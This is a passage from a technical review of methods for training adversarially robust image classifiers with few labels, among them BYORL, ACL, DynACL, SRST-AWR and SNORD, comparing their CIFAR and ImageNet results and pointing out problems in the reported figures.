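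BYORL did best against attacks that could change the input by a straight-line (L2) distance of at most 128/255. All the BYORL results were measured against a strong combination of attacks: the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, MultiTargeted with 20 restarts, and Square Attack. The networks are ResNet-34s, at twice the normal width without web images and four times the normal width with the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues selected.

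| Model | Labels | Web images | Robust, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYORL | 500 | none | 65.43% |
| Earlier best without them | 50,000 | none | 69.24% |
| BYORL | 500 | 500,000 | 75.50% |
| Earlier best overall | 50,000 | – | 72.91% |
| BYORL | 50,000 | 500,000 | 77.61% |

With 1% of the labels, BYORL beat the best earlier model, which had used all of them. Using all the labels raised BYORL's accuracy by only another 2.1 points, and accuracy had already levelled off with about 5% of them.

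The figure of 500 labels leaves out two other uses of labels. As in RST's tests with few labels, the classifier that selected the web images had learned from all 50,000 labels. Gowal and colleagues also used 1,024 labelled validation images to decide when to stop training the linear classifier. They say that this classifier hardly overfits, so the validation labels probably matter little. Without web images, the result does not depend on the selection, and BYORL stayed 3.8 points below the fully labelled model.

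The robustness comes from the encoder's features. A linear classifier trained without attacks on top of the best encoder still reached 77.09% robust accuracy. With an ordinary BYOL encoder, even an adversarially trained linear classifier reached only 0.05%.

### Results against ℓ∞ attacks, transfer and cost

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value is much harder. Changing every value by that amount produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. With 50,000 labels, the 500,000 web images and the widest network, BYORL reached 84.96% clean accuracy and 52.75% robust accuracy under the combined attack. With the same images, RST had reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. BYORL still beat UAT-FT by a wide margin when labels were scarce, but fell a few points behind when they were plentiful. CIFAR-100 results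 were similar, although Gowal and colleagues had expected a larger advantage there.

They suspect that the random alterations make the task too hard when the attack is this strong. Lowering the strength of the colour changes from 0.5 to 0.3 helped by only 0.34 points. Wider networks did not help much either. Without web images, and apparently with all the labels, robust accuracy was 41.30% at normal width, 43.24% at double width and 43.19% at four times the width.

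Training also needs an unusually thorough attack. The next table gives results for the double-width network under the combined attack at ε = 8/255, again apparently with all the labels.

| PGD steps in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| Robust accuracy | 1.1% | 37.9% | 42.6% | 43.4% |

Training against a five-step attack led to gradient masking, where the network makes the short attack fail without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues needed only seven steps to train a robust classifier. The main experiments use 40 steps with an adaptive step size, attack both views and run for 1,000 passes through the data. Training on 32 Google TPU v3 cores took about 19 hours for the double-width network and three days for the widest one.

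Features that do not depend on CIFAR-10's classes might transfer better to other tasks. To test this, Gowal and colleagues froze encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced-size version of STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Each cell gives robust accuracy with 1%, 10% and 100% of the new dataset's labels.

| Attack | New dataset | BYORL features | UAT-FT features |
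|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 128/255 | STL-10 | 33.9 / 53.2 / 57.9% | 37.7 / 42.2 / 53.2% |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | CIFAR-100 | 10.1 / 22.5 / 28.2% | 3.7 / 10.8 / 14.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | STL-10 | 24.2 / 36.3 / 37.3% | 23.5 / 36.5 / 37.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 5.3 / 10.1 / 14.8% | 2.2 / 4.9 / 7.2% |

On CIFAR-100, BYORL's features are at least twice as good in nearly every case. On STL-10 the results are mixed. Under ℓ2 attacks, BYORL's features are 11 points ahead with 10% of the labels but about 4 points behind with 1%, and under ℓ∞ attacks the two methods are within a point of each other. The less consistent advantage on STL-10 is unsurprising, since a network trained to separate CIFAR-10's classes has already learned most of the features needed for STL-10. Even the better CIFAR-100 results are well below those of networks trained directly on CIFAR-100.

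BYORL also works on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 four times the normal width and ε = 4/255, it reached a robust accuracy of 45.44% with all the labels, 41.58% with a tenth of them and 31.57% with a hundredth, measured under the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. The best earlier result with all the labels was 47.00%.

### Contrastive methods

BYORL's main rivals rule out constant outputs in a more direct way. In contrastive learning, two views of the same image should have similar features, and views of different images should have different ones. For a view with output z, whose partner has output z⁺, the loss is

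$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/t)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/t)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, t is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. If every output were the same, each of the N terms in the sum would be equal and the loss would be ln N. For a batch of 512 images with two views each, that is about 6.9, far from the minimum. The drawback is that the method needs large batches to supply enough comparisons, which is one reason Gowal and colleagues built on BYOL instead.

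An attacker can increase this loss in the same way that PGD increases a classification loss. The three best-known robust versions differ in what they attack and how they use class information.

| Method | What the attack changes | How classes enter |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | both altered views | labels train a teacher after pretraining |
| AdvCL | the unaltered image, as a third view | clusters serve as classes throughout pretraining |
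| DynACL++ | both views, with alterations that fade | clusters serve as classes in a short final stage |

#### ACL

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared three ways of pre-training: attacking both views, attacking one, and training on a clean pair and an attacked pair side by side. They then adversarially trained the whole ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Robust accuracy under PGD was 50.12% after attacking both views, 52.11% after attacking one and 52.82% after side-by-side training, compared with 49.36% for a network that started from random weights. That network had a clean accuracy of 79.90%, which fell to 78.68% with pre-training that attacked both views and rose to 82.19% with the side-by-side version.

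The encoder uses the same weights for clean and attacked pairs, except in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard range. Clean and attacked images produce very different values, and sharing the batch normalisation settings reduced robust accuracy to 40.10%. These few settings have a large effect on accuracy. With the encoder frozen and an ordinary linear classifier on top, the settings for clean images gave 91.02% clean and 0.20% robust accuracy, while those for attacked images gave 79.76% clean and 30.31% robust accuracy.

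When labels are scarce, ACL provides better initial weights for pseudo-labelling. The pretrained network first learns from the labelled images through standard training and produces soft pseudo-labels. Adversarial training then starts again from the pretrained weights, using all the images. The table gives clean and PGD accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | UAT++ | ACL |
|---|---|---|
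| 5,000 | 70.79% / 50.43% | 76.66% / 51.09% |
| 500 | 41.88% / 30.46% | 75.66% / 50.67% |

With 500 labels, ACL's pseudo-labels were correct for 86.73% of the training images, while UAT++'s were correct for only 37.67%. This is good evidence that a weak teacher caused the collapse Gowal and colleagues observed, since the same kind of robust training worked well once the pseudo-labels improved.

#### AdvCL

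In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) noticed that ACL perturbs heavily cropped and recoloured images, while a real attacker perturbs whole ones. Their method, AdvCL, therefore attacks the original image and adds the result as a third view. With a frozen ResNet-18 encoder, an ordinary linear classifier and 50,000 labels, this change alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from about 43% to 50.19%. AdvCL also adds a fourth view that keeps only the image's fine detail.

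AdvCL also runs ordinary adversarial training during pretraining, with cluster numbers in place of labels. The clusters come from grouping the features of a separate network trained on ImageNet without labels. This is meant to make the features separate groups of images as well as individual images, because the final task is to tell classes apart.

The complete method reached 50.45% under PGD, 7.6 points above ACL. Under AutoAttack the lead was only 3.4 points, 42.57% against 39.13%. It is also unclear where the lead comes from. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) replaced the ImageNet network with one trained on CIFAR-10, and AdvCL's AutoAttack accuracy fell to 37.46%, no better than ACL's. Fan and colleagues had made a similar replacement and lost only 0.35 points under PGD. Clean accuracy was 80.34% in their run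 and 73.23% in the later one, so the two groups must have trained quite different models.

#### DynACL

Luo and colleagues traced the problem to the strength of the alterations. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had found that unaltered CIFAR-10 images of different classes are always far apart. But at full strength, a crop may keep as little as a tenth of the picture, so two pictures of different classes with black or white areas can yield identical crops. The smallest distance between classes is then close to zero, and no classifier can be robust on both crops. Weak alterations avoid this, but contrastive learning then learns poor features. The best constant strength, half of the full strength, gave 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack.

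DynACL trains without labels for 1,000 epochs. It starts with data augmentation at full strength and lowers it by a twentieth of that strength every 50 epochs, while raising the weight on the attacked pair. DynACL++ then groups the images by their features and runs 25 epochs of TRADES with the groups as classes, so it doesn't need labels either.

The table shows AutoAttack results at 8/255 for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In the middle columns, the encoder is frozen and an ordinary linear classifier learns from all 50,000 labels. In the last column, the whole network trains adversarially on those labels.

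| Pretraining | Clean, frozen | AutoAttack, frozen | AutoAttack, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 84.35% | 46.23% | 48.96% |
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet | 80.85% | 42.57% | 49.97% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 50.31% |

Without labels, DynACL++ learned features as robust as those from adversarial training with labels, but accuracy on clean images was 4.5 points lower. The methods perform almost equally once the whole network is trained on all the labels. With 500 labels and the same teacher-and-student procedure, DynACL++ reached 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack and ACL reached 45.65%.

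DynACL also borrows BYOL's averaged network. When Luo and colleagues added it to a version that already had a stop-gradient, clean accuracy rose from 75.00% to 77.41% and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 45%. That fits the view that averaging improves features but is not what keeps them from collapsing. Pretraining on one RTX 3090 graphics card took 29 hours for DynACL, 30 for DynACL++, 33 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL.

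### Partial labels inside the attack

All of these methods keep pretraining separate from learning the classes. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) combines the two in a single stage. Its method, WSCAT, is based on the idea that networks rely partly on fragile features, patterns that go with a class but that a small change to the input can destroy. An ordinary attack only has to change the network's prediction, so it may disturb some fragile features and leave others intact, and the network keeps using the intact ones.

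WSCAT therefore gives the attacker a second aim. Let z′ be the features of the attacked image, and let P be the set of images in the batch that the current network puts in the same class as the clean image. The contrastive term is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{s(z',z_p)}}{\sum_n e^{s(z',z_n)}}$$

where s measures similarity and n runs over the batch. The attacker maximises the usual KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions plus β times this term. An attack on a picture of a dog thus also has to make its features unlike those of other apparent dogs. Training then minimises the same sum, together with the ordinary loss on clean images.

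That ordinary loss uses the labels. A teacher is trained on labelled and unlabelled images with Mean Teacher, a method in which a student network learns to match a slowly averaged copy of itself. The teacher supplies fixed pseudo-labels, whereas the set P changes as the network changes. When Zhang, Wu and Yang built P from the fixed pseudo-labels instead, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.23% to 50.77%, so updating P during training helped a little here.

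They justify the extra term as a way to reduce the information that clean and attacked features share. The standard contrastive loss gives only a lower bound on that information, and reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the information itself falls. They acknowledge this and add the class predictions as a remedy, but they support the remedy mainly with experiments.

The table shows clean and AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255 for a WRN-28-10. ImageNet32-100 contains images from 100 ImageNet classes at 32-by-32 pixels. The middle row shows results with an ordinary teacher like RST's instead of Mean Teacher.

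| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | ImageNet32-100, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 73.2% / 42.9% | 47.5% / 16.6% | 28.6% / 3.7% |
| WSCAT, ordinary teacher | 76.7% / 48.0% | 51.7% / 18.7% | 31.4% / 4.6% |
| WSCAT | 80.9% / 52.2% | 55.1% / 21.9% | 34.6% / 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, about 5 of the 9 points gained over RST come from the new attack and the other 4 from the better teacher. On the two harder datasets, the teacher contributes more than the attack. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 5 minutes 15 seconds with the new attack, one second longer than with RST.

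The results here don't include RST with the better teacher. Ye and colleagues report 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for RST on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a smaller network. That is almost 8 points above the RST figure here and only 1.5 below WSCAT, so most of WSCAT's lead over RST may reflect a weak baseline.

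## Better teachers when labels are scarce

RST and UAT++ train their teacher on the labelled images alone, although a FixMatch teacher makes far fewer mistakes when labels are scarce. Yang and colleagues later used a FixMatch teacher in SRST-AWR, and Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) used one in SNORD, which they introduced in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. Both methods also change the student's loss or targets, and both papers include experiments that separate the effect of these changes from that of the teacher.

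### Two bounds for unlabelled images

SRST-AWR stands for semi-supervised robust self-training with adaptively weighted regularisation. Its loss starts from a weakness of the smoothness loss, which also counts images that the model already had wrong. Yang and colleagues derive two tighter bounds. Let z be an allowed change of x that alters the predicted class f(x), if there is one. Then

$$R_{\text{robust}} \le R_{\text{clean}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x)\ne f(z)\}\; P(y\ne f(z)\,|\,x)\big]$$

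$$R_{\text{robust}} \le R_{\text{clean}} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x)\ne f(z)\}\; P(y= f(x)\,|\,x)\big]$$

An attack adds to the robust error only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The first bound uses the probability that the answer is wrong after the attack, and the second uses the probability that it was right before the attack. The second bound is an equality because its last term is the boundary error written with probabilities. The first bound also counts images that the model gets wrong both before and after the attack, which cannot happen with only two classes.

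Suppose an image belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7, class 2 with probability 0.2 and class 3 with probability 0.1. The table shows how much the image adds to each bound.

| The attack changes the answer | Smoothness loss | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| from 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both added terms contain the true class probabilities rather than the image's own label. Those probabilities are unknown, so Yang and colleagues substitute the teacher's. The theorems therefore motivate the loss but do not guarantee anything about a student whose teacher is often wrong.

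### The weight of a single image

To get a loss that a network can minimise, Yang and colleagues replace the indicator with the KL divergence between the student's clean and attacked predictions. The two probabilities become a weight on that divergence:

$$w(x) = \beta\sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p_\theta(c|x) + (1-\beta)\Big(1-\sum_c p_T(c|x)\,p_\theta(c|x')\Big)$$

Here p_T is the teacher's prediction, p_θ is the student's, and x′ is the attacked image. The first sum measures how far the student agrees with the teacher on the clean image, and the second measures its agreement after the attack. The best robustness on CIFAR-10 came from β = 1/2, which gives the two bounds equal influence. The weight then simplifies to

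$$w(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sum_c p_T(c|x)\,\big(p_\theta(c|x)-p_\theta(c|x')\big)$$

so it is above one half when the attack pulls the student away from the teacher, and below one half when the attack pushes the student towards the teacher.

The earlier student's prediction moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) under attack. If the teacher predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the agreement falls from 0.475 to 0.305 and the weight is 0.585. If the teacher predicts (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the agreement rises from 0.305 to 0.475 and the weight is 0.415. In the second case the student is probably wrong about the clean image, so the loss penalises it less for changing its answer under attack.

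The complete loss has three parts:

1. **Labelled images.** The student learns the true label from the clean image, with label smoothing. On CIFAR-10 the target is 0.82 for the right class and 0.02 for each of the others. This discourages overconfident predictions, which would distort the weights.
2. **Soft targets.** On clean unlabelled images, the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities, slightly flattened. This KL term has a weight of 4.
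3. **Weighted stability.** On the same images, the loss adds the KL divergence between the student's clean and attacked predictions, multiplied by w(x) and by a constant λ, which is 20 on CIFAR-10.

With these settings, the stability term for the example is about 1.20 under the first teacher and 0.85 under the second. In RST it would be 0.61 under either teacher.

The teacher's targets are fixed, but the stability term's target is the student's own clean prediction, which changes as the student trains. Yang and colleagues attack the training images with 10 steps of PGD. They maximise the KL divergence on CIFAR-10, but found this unstable on the other datasets, so there they attack the teacher's predicted class. Uesato and colleagues had also preferred to attack a hard label when training UAT-OT.

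### Results with 4,000 labels or fewer

The next table gives the accuracy of the two kinds of teacher on clean images, followed by the students' clean and AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255. RST and UAT++ use the ordinary teacher, and SRST-AWR uses the FixMatch teacher.

| Dataset, labels, network | Ordinary teacher | FixMatch teacher | RST | UAT++ | SRST-AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000, WRN-28-5 | 81.8% | 95.9% | 79.8% / 46.7% | 79.8% / 46.5% | 84.6% / 51.7% |
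| CIFAR-100, 4,000, WRN-28-8 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 47.4% / 14.7% | 47.0% / 19.7% | 54.3% / 25.6% |
| SVHN, 1,000, WRN-28-2 | 83.5% | 97.1% | 86.5% / 42.4% | 91.1% / 46.8% | 91.9% / 50.8% |
| STL-10, 1,000, WRN-28-5 | 56.6% | 92.5% | 60.8% / 34.0% | 58.6% / 40.1% | 89.6% / 70.0% |

SRST-AWR has the highest score on both accuracy measures for every dataset. Its lead is largest on STL-10, where the FixMatch teacher is 36 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

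A single pair of accuracies can mislead, because changing the weight on any method's stability term can raise clean accuracy at the expense of robust accuracy, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues therefore varied this weight on CIFAR-10 and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The SRST-AWR curve lay above the RST and UAT++ curves throughout, under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. It also lay above the curve for RST with a FixMatch teacher, so the choice of weight does not explain SRST-AWR's lead.

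They also compared SRST-AWR with methods that use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. With the same network, TRADES reached 83.90% clean accuracy and 51.72% under AutoAttack, almost the same as SRST-AWR with 4,000 labels. But TRADES has neither the weight nor the soft targets, so the two methods differ in their loss as well as in the number of labels. Yang and colleagues got 87.01% and 51.97% when they trained with their weighted loss on all the labels. Compared with this result, using only 4,000 labels lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and made almost no difference to robustness.

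### The teacher's share of the gain

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the teacher by training students with both kinds of teacher under each loss. All students are WRN-28-5 networks with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Student's loss | Ordinary teacher | FixMatch teacher |
|---|---|---|
| RST | 79.77% / 46.69% | 83.41% / 49.32% |
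| UAT++ | 79.84% / 46.53% | 84.49% / 48.46% |
| SRST-AWR | 82.40% / 49.34% | 84.56% / 51.72% |

The better teacher adds 1.9 to 2.6 points of robust accuracy and 2.2 to 4.7 points of clean accuracy. Changing the loss from RST to SRST-AWR adds a similar amount of robust accuracy, 2.4 to 2.7 points, whichever teacher supplies the labels, so the two improvements are nearly independent.

Most of the gain from the loss seems to come from the soft targets. With hard labels from the same FixMatch teacher, SRST-AWR dropped from 51.72% to 50.02% under AutoAttack, only 0.7 points above RST, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain from the loss may also be smaller than the table suggests. Using the same network and number of labels, Ye and colleagues measured 50.7% for RST and 51.7% for SRST-AWR.

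The weight appears to matter more when there are fewer labels. The table compares SRST-AWR with a version that gives every image a weight of 1, using the same networks as before. Each entry again gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset and labels | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 79.1% / 43.9% | 82.9% / 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 29.7% / 14.4% | 33.7% / 16.8% |
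| SVHN, 100 | 72.9% / 45.1% | 80.1% / 48.7% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 88.2% / 63.4% | 90.6% / 72.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SRST-AWR lost only one point of robust accuracy when the number of labels fell from 4,000 to 500. On CIFAR-100, it lost almost 9 points of robust accuracy and 21 points of clean accuracy when the number fell from 4,000 to 2,000. FixMatch then had only 20 labelled images per class to learn from, compared with 50 per class on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels.

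### Problems in the reported figures

Yang and colleagues first write that they chose their final models by highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on the test set, but later in the same section they write that they used a validation set. Selection on the test set would make the results slightly too high. With 10,000 test images, chance moves an accuracy near 50% by about half a point, so selection could affect comparisons between results within a point of each other, but it could hardly produce a lead of 5 points. The close agreement with Ye and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 is also reassuring.

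The paper's results with all labels have a second problem. The row for TRADES combined with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, has the same three accuracies and three standard errors as the row for SRST-AWR with 4,000 labels. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the paper provides no usable baseline for its claim that the weighted loss improves on TRADES when both use AWP.

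The STL-10 results are also inconsistent. SRST-AWR has an AutoAttack accuracy of 69.99% in the main comparison and 72.51% in the comparison of weights, although the number of labels, the network and the listed settings are the same. The difference is about ten times the standard error of either figure. SRST-AWR still has a large lead over RST, but the smaller differences on this dataset are less trustworthy.

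### How SNORD makes its targets

SNORD also begins with a FixMatch teacher, and its student minimises the RST loss with the usual weight of 6 on the stability term. What changes is the target for the clean image. Wu and colleagues mix the teacher's probabilities p(x) with a one-hot label, which gives a single class a probability of 1:

$$\hat y = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{one-hot}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

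For a labelled image, the one-hot label is the true class. For an unlabelled image, it is a class drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities, rather than the teacher's top class.

For example, let the teacher rate an unlabelled image 55% cat, 40% dog and 5% horse. The draw gives one of three targets:

| Class drawn | Chance | Target for cat, dog, horse |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 55% | (0.775, 0.2, 0.025) |
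| Dog | 40% | (0.275, 0.7, 0.025) |
| Horse | 5% | (0.275, 0.2, 0.525) |

Always taking the top class would give the student the first target every time, so its training would never reflect that the image might well be a dog. Wu and colleagues found that sampling worked better on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They describe the mixture as a way of sharpening the teacher's labels, but it does not sharpen them on average. The cat and dog targets are sharper than the teacher's prediction, and the rare horse target is flatter. The average of the three, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the teacher's prediction, (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the average gradient for a given state of the network is the same as with plain soft labels. On unlabelled images, sampling therefore only adds random variation to the soft labels, which may reduce overfitting.

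On labelled images, the mixture softens the true label. Wu and colleagues justify this with an argument from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). An attacked image usually keeps the clean image's label, although the attack has changed what the image shows. That label is then slightly wrong, and the paper links robust overfitting to this hidden noise.

The last part of SNORD is a teacher that keeps training while the student trains. On the two CIFAR datasets, the student starts after the teacher has trained for 128 epochs, then receives new targets after every five further epochs of teacher training. The teacher is also given a weakly altered version of each image, which varies its predictions further. The targets change during training, as they do in UAT-OT, but SNORD's come from a separate network that never undergoes adversarial training and so keeps its high clean accuracy.

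### From 45 labels to 4,500

Wu and colleagues held out a tenth of the CIFAR training images for validation, so 0.1% of the remaining labels is 45, or four to five per class. They compared SNORD with UAT++ and with ACL and DynACL++, which start from robust features learned without labels. The table gives the clean and AutoAttack accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Labels | UAT++ | ACL | DynACL++ | SNORD |
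|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (0.1%) | 24.87% / 11.25% | 48.02% / 31.04% | 64.34% / 44.27% | 71.71% / 47.12% |
| 90 (0.2%) | 31.79% / 17.93% | 68.38% / 41.89% | 70.34% / 44.46% | 76.83% / 49.74% |
| 225 (0.5%) | 41.47% / 22.29% | 71.99% / 45.26% | 69.92% / 45.49% | 80.99% / 49.48% |
| 450 (1%) | 49.75% / 27.16% | 75.45% / 46.18% | 76.77% / 46.95% | 80.60% / 49.47% |
| 2,250 (5%) | 70.41% / 42.69% | 77.77% / 47.11% | 79.07% / 48.01% | 81.96% / 49.29% |
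| 4,500 (10%) | 76.34% / 46.11% | 76.37% / 47.14% | 78.34% / 48.56% | 82.73% / 49.14% |

SNORD's robust accuracy stops improving at 90 labels, but its clean accuracy rises by another 6 points between 90 and 4,500 labels. Its lead over DynACL++ under AutoAttack shrinks from 5.3 points with 90 labels to 0.6 with 4,500, while its lead in clean accuracy stays above 4 points.

The UAT++ column needs some caution because Uesato and colleagues had not released their training code, so Wu and colleagues wrote their own version. Their version reached 45.83% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 2,250 labels, whereas the original UAT reached 51.9% with 2,000 labels against the same kind of attack. The original network was larger, which may explain part of the difference. For ACL and DynACL++, Wu and colleagues used the higher of the published figure and their own result, so these are stronger baselines.

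The smallest label counts also exclude the validation set. Wu and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD on 5,000 labelled validation images, more than 100 times as many labels as the 45 used for training. They ran each setting once. Two seeds gave nearly identical AutoAttack results with 5% of the labels, but this is weak evidence about training with 45 labels, where the choice of labelled images could matter much more.

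The next table covers harder datasets, with the same network and attack. TinyImageNet-200 has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Dataset and labels | UAT++ | ACL | DynACL++ | SNORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 450 (1%) | – | 27.87% / 16.51% | 35.34% / 18.43% | 35.44% / 19.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 900 (2%) | – | 32.10% / 17.70% | 32.92% / 18.48% | 44.14% / 22.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,250 (5%) | – | 42.57% / 21.90% | 42.81% / 21.89% | 48.09% / 23.42% |
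| CIFAR-100, 4,500 (10%) | – | 44.05% / 22.33% | 45.64% / 23.79% | 52.03% / 23.94% |
| TinyImageNet-200, 10% | 31.96% / 9.26% | – | – | 41.70% / 15.26% |
| TinyImageNet-200, 20% | 33.36% / 9.88% | – | – | 46.84% / 16.70% |

On CIFAR-100, UAT++'s accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below 20% even with 10% of the labels. With 1% of the labels, SNORD was hardly better than DynACL++, which Wu and colleagues attribute to SNORD's many wrong pseudo-labels. With 10%, the two were almost equal under AutoAttack, but SNORD was 6.4 points more accurate on clean images. On TinyImageNet-200, TRADES with all the labels reached 48.49% clean accuracy and 17.35% under AutoAttack. SNORD came within a point of that AutoAttack accuracy with a fifth of the labels.

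In a revised abstract for the ICLR conference, Wu and colleagues claim that SNORD improves robust accuracy by up to 22% over prior methods. Under AutoAttack, its largest lead over the best earlier method in these tables is 5.3 percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and 6.8 on TinyImageNet-200, where UAT++ is the only earlier method compared. The 22% does match a relative gain on CIFAR-100 with 2% of the labels, where accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 21.33% with DynACL++ to 26.14% with SNORD.

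### What the other parts of SNORD add

Wu and colleagues also added the components one at a time. The networks and attack are as before.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 450 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,250 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 55.58% / 31.68% | 33.90% / 14.47% |
| FixMatch teacher | 79.91% / 48.72% | 48.57% / 22.78% |
| FixMatch teacher, mixed labels | 81.81% / 49.09% | 49.84% / 23.13% |
| FixMatch teacher, continued training | 81.55% / 48.34% | 48.52% / 23.34% |
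| All parts | 80.60% / 49.47% | 48.29% / 23.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the FixMatch teacher raises AutoAttack accuracy by 17.0 points, from 31.68% to 48.72%. Mixed labels and continued training together add only 0.75 points, and continued training without mixed labels slightly lowers accuracy. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the teacher adds 8.3 points and the other two changes together add 0.6. Targets that change as the teacher learns therefore have little advantage over fixed targets from a good teacher.

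The smaller parts help more when the teacher is weaker. With 450 CIFAR-10 labels, adding them to ACL raised clean accuracy from 75.45% to 81.21% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.18% to 48.16%. Starting SNORD's student from DynACL++'s pretrained weights raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.47% to 50.37%, but the same change on CIFAR-100 with 2,250 labels lowered it slightly. Training SNORD on either CIFAR dataset takes about 32 hours on one RTX 3090, roughly as long as training ACL or DynACL++.

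The ablation also casts doubt on the large effect reported for SRST-AWR's weight. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.72% under AutoAttack with 450 labels, a FixMatch teacher and no image weights. Yang and colleagues' unweighted version reached only 43.93%, despite having 500 labels and a wide residual network. Their baseline may therefore have been poorly tuned, in which case the weight adds less than the 6.8 points in their comparison.

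### How much wrong pseudo-labels matter

Differences in teacher error rate explain much of the apparent conflict between the 17-point gain from better labels and Uesato and colleagues' finding that UAT-FT tolerated many wrong pseudo-labels. In their study, robust accuracy was roughly flat until the teacher's error rate reached 23%. The next table lists experiments that changed the teacher but not the student's training. All use CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

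| Student and labels | Teacher's error rate | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST, 4,000 (Yang and colleagues) | 18% → 4% | 46.7% → 49.3% | AutoAttack |
| WSCAT, 4,000 (Zhang, Wu and Yang) | 21% → 12% | 48.0% → 52.2% | AutoAttack |
| Self-training with selected web images, 500 (Ghosh and colleagues) | 21% → 13% | 39.8% → 40.5% | 40-step PGD |
| SNORD's student without its other parts, 450 (Wu and colleagues) | not reported → under 15% | 31.7% → 48.7% | AutoAttack |

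When the ordinary teacher is wrong on about a fifth of the images, replacing it adds 1 to 4 points. The large gain occurs only with 450 labels. Wu and colleagues do not give the ordinary teacher's error rate in that setting, but Jiang and colleagues found that 62% of UAT++'s pseudo-labels were wrong with 500 labels. That error rate is far above the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw a flat curve.

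The students also had different numbers of true labels. Uesato and colleagues always gave the student true labels for 4,000 of 20,000 images. In the SNORD experiment, only 450 of 45,000 images had true labels, so nearly everything the student learned about the classes came from the teacher.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on CIFAR-100. As the error rate rose from 30% to about 50%, clean accuracy fell by around 30% and AutoAttack accuracy by around 20%. They concluded that noisy labels do serious damage, whereas Uesato and colleagues had concluded the opposite from similar error rates on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared their students with an oracle trained on all the true labels, while Uesato and colleagues emphasised that a student whose teacher was wrong on 48% of images still beat the best method without unlabelled images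 by 6.3 points.

That method reached about 32.5% under 20-step PGD, so the student with the poor teacher must have reached about 39%. With accurate pseudo-labels it probably reached around 50%, so the poor teacher caused a relative loss of roughly a fifth, close to that on CIFAR-100. When about half the pseudo-labels are wrong, using them is still much better than using no unlabelled images, but clearly worse than using true labels. When errors are rare, pseudo-labels work almost as well as true labels. Only 1.6% of Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labels on SVHN were wrong, and their student came within half a point of the one trained with true labels.

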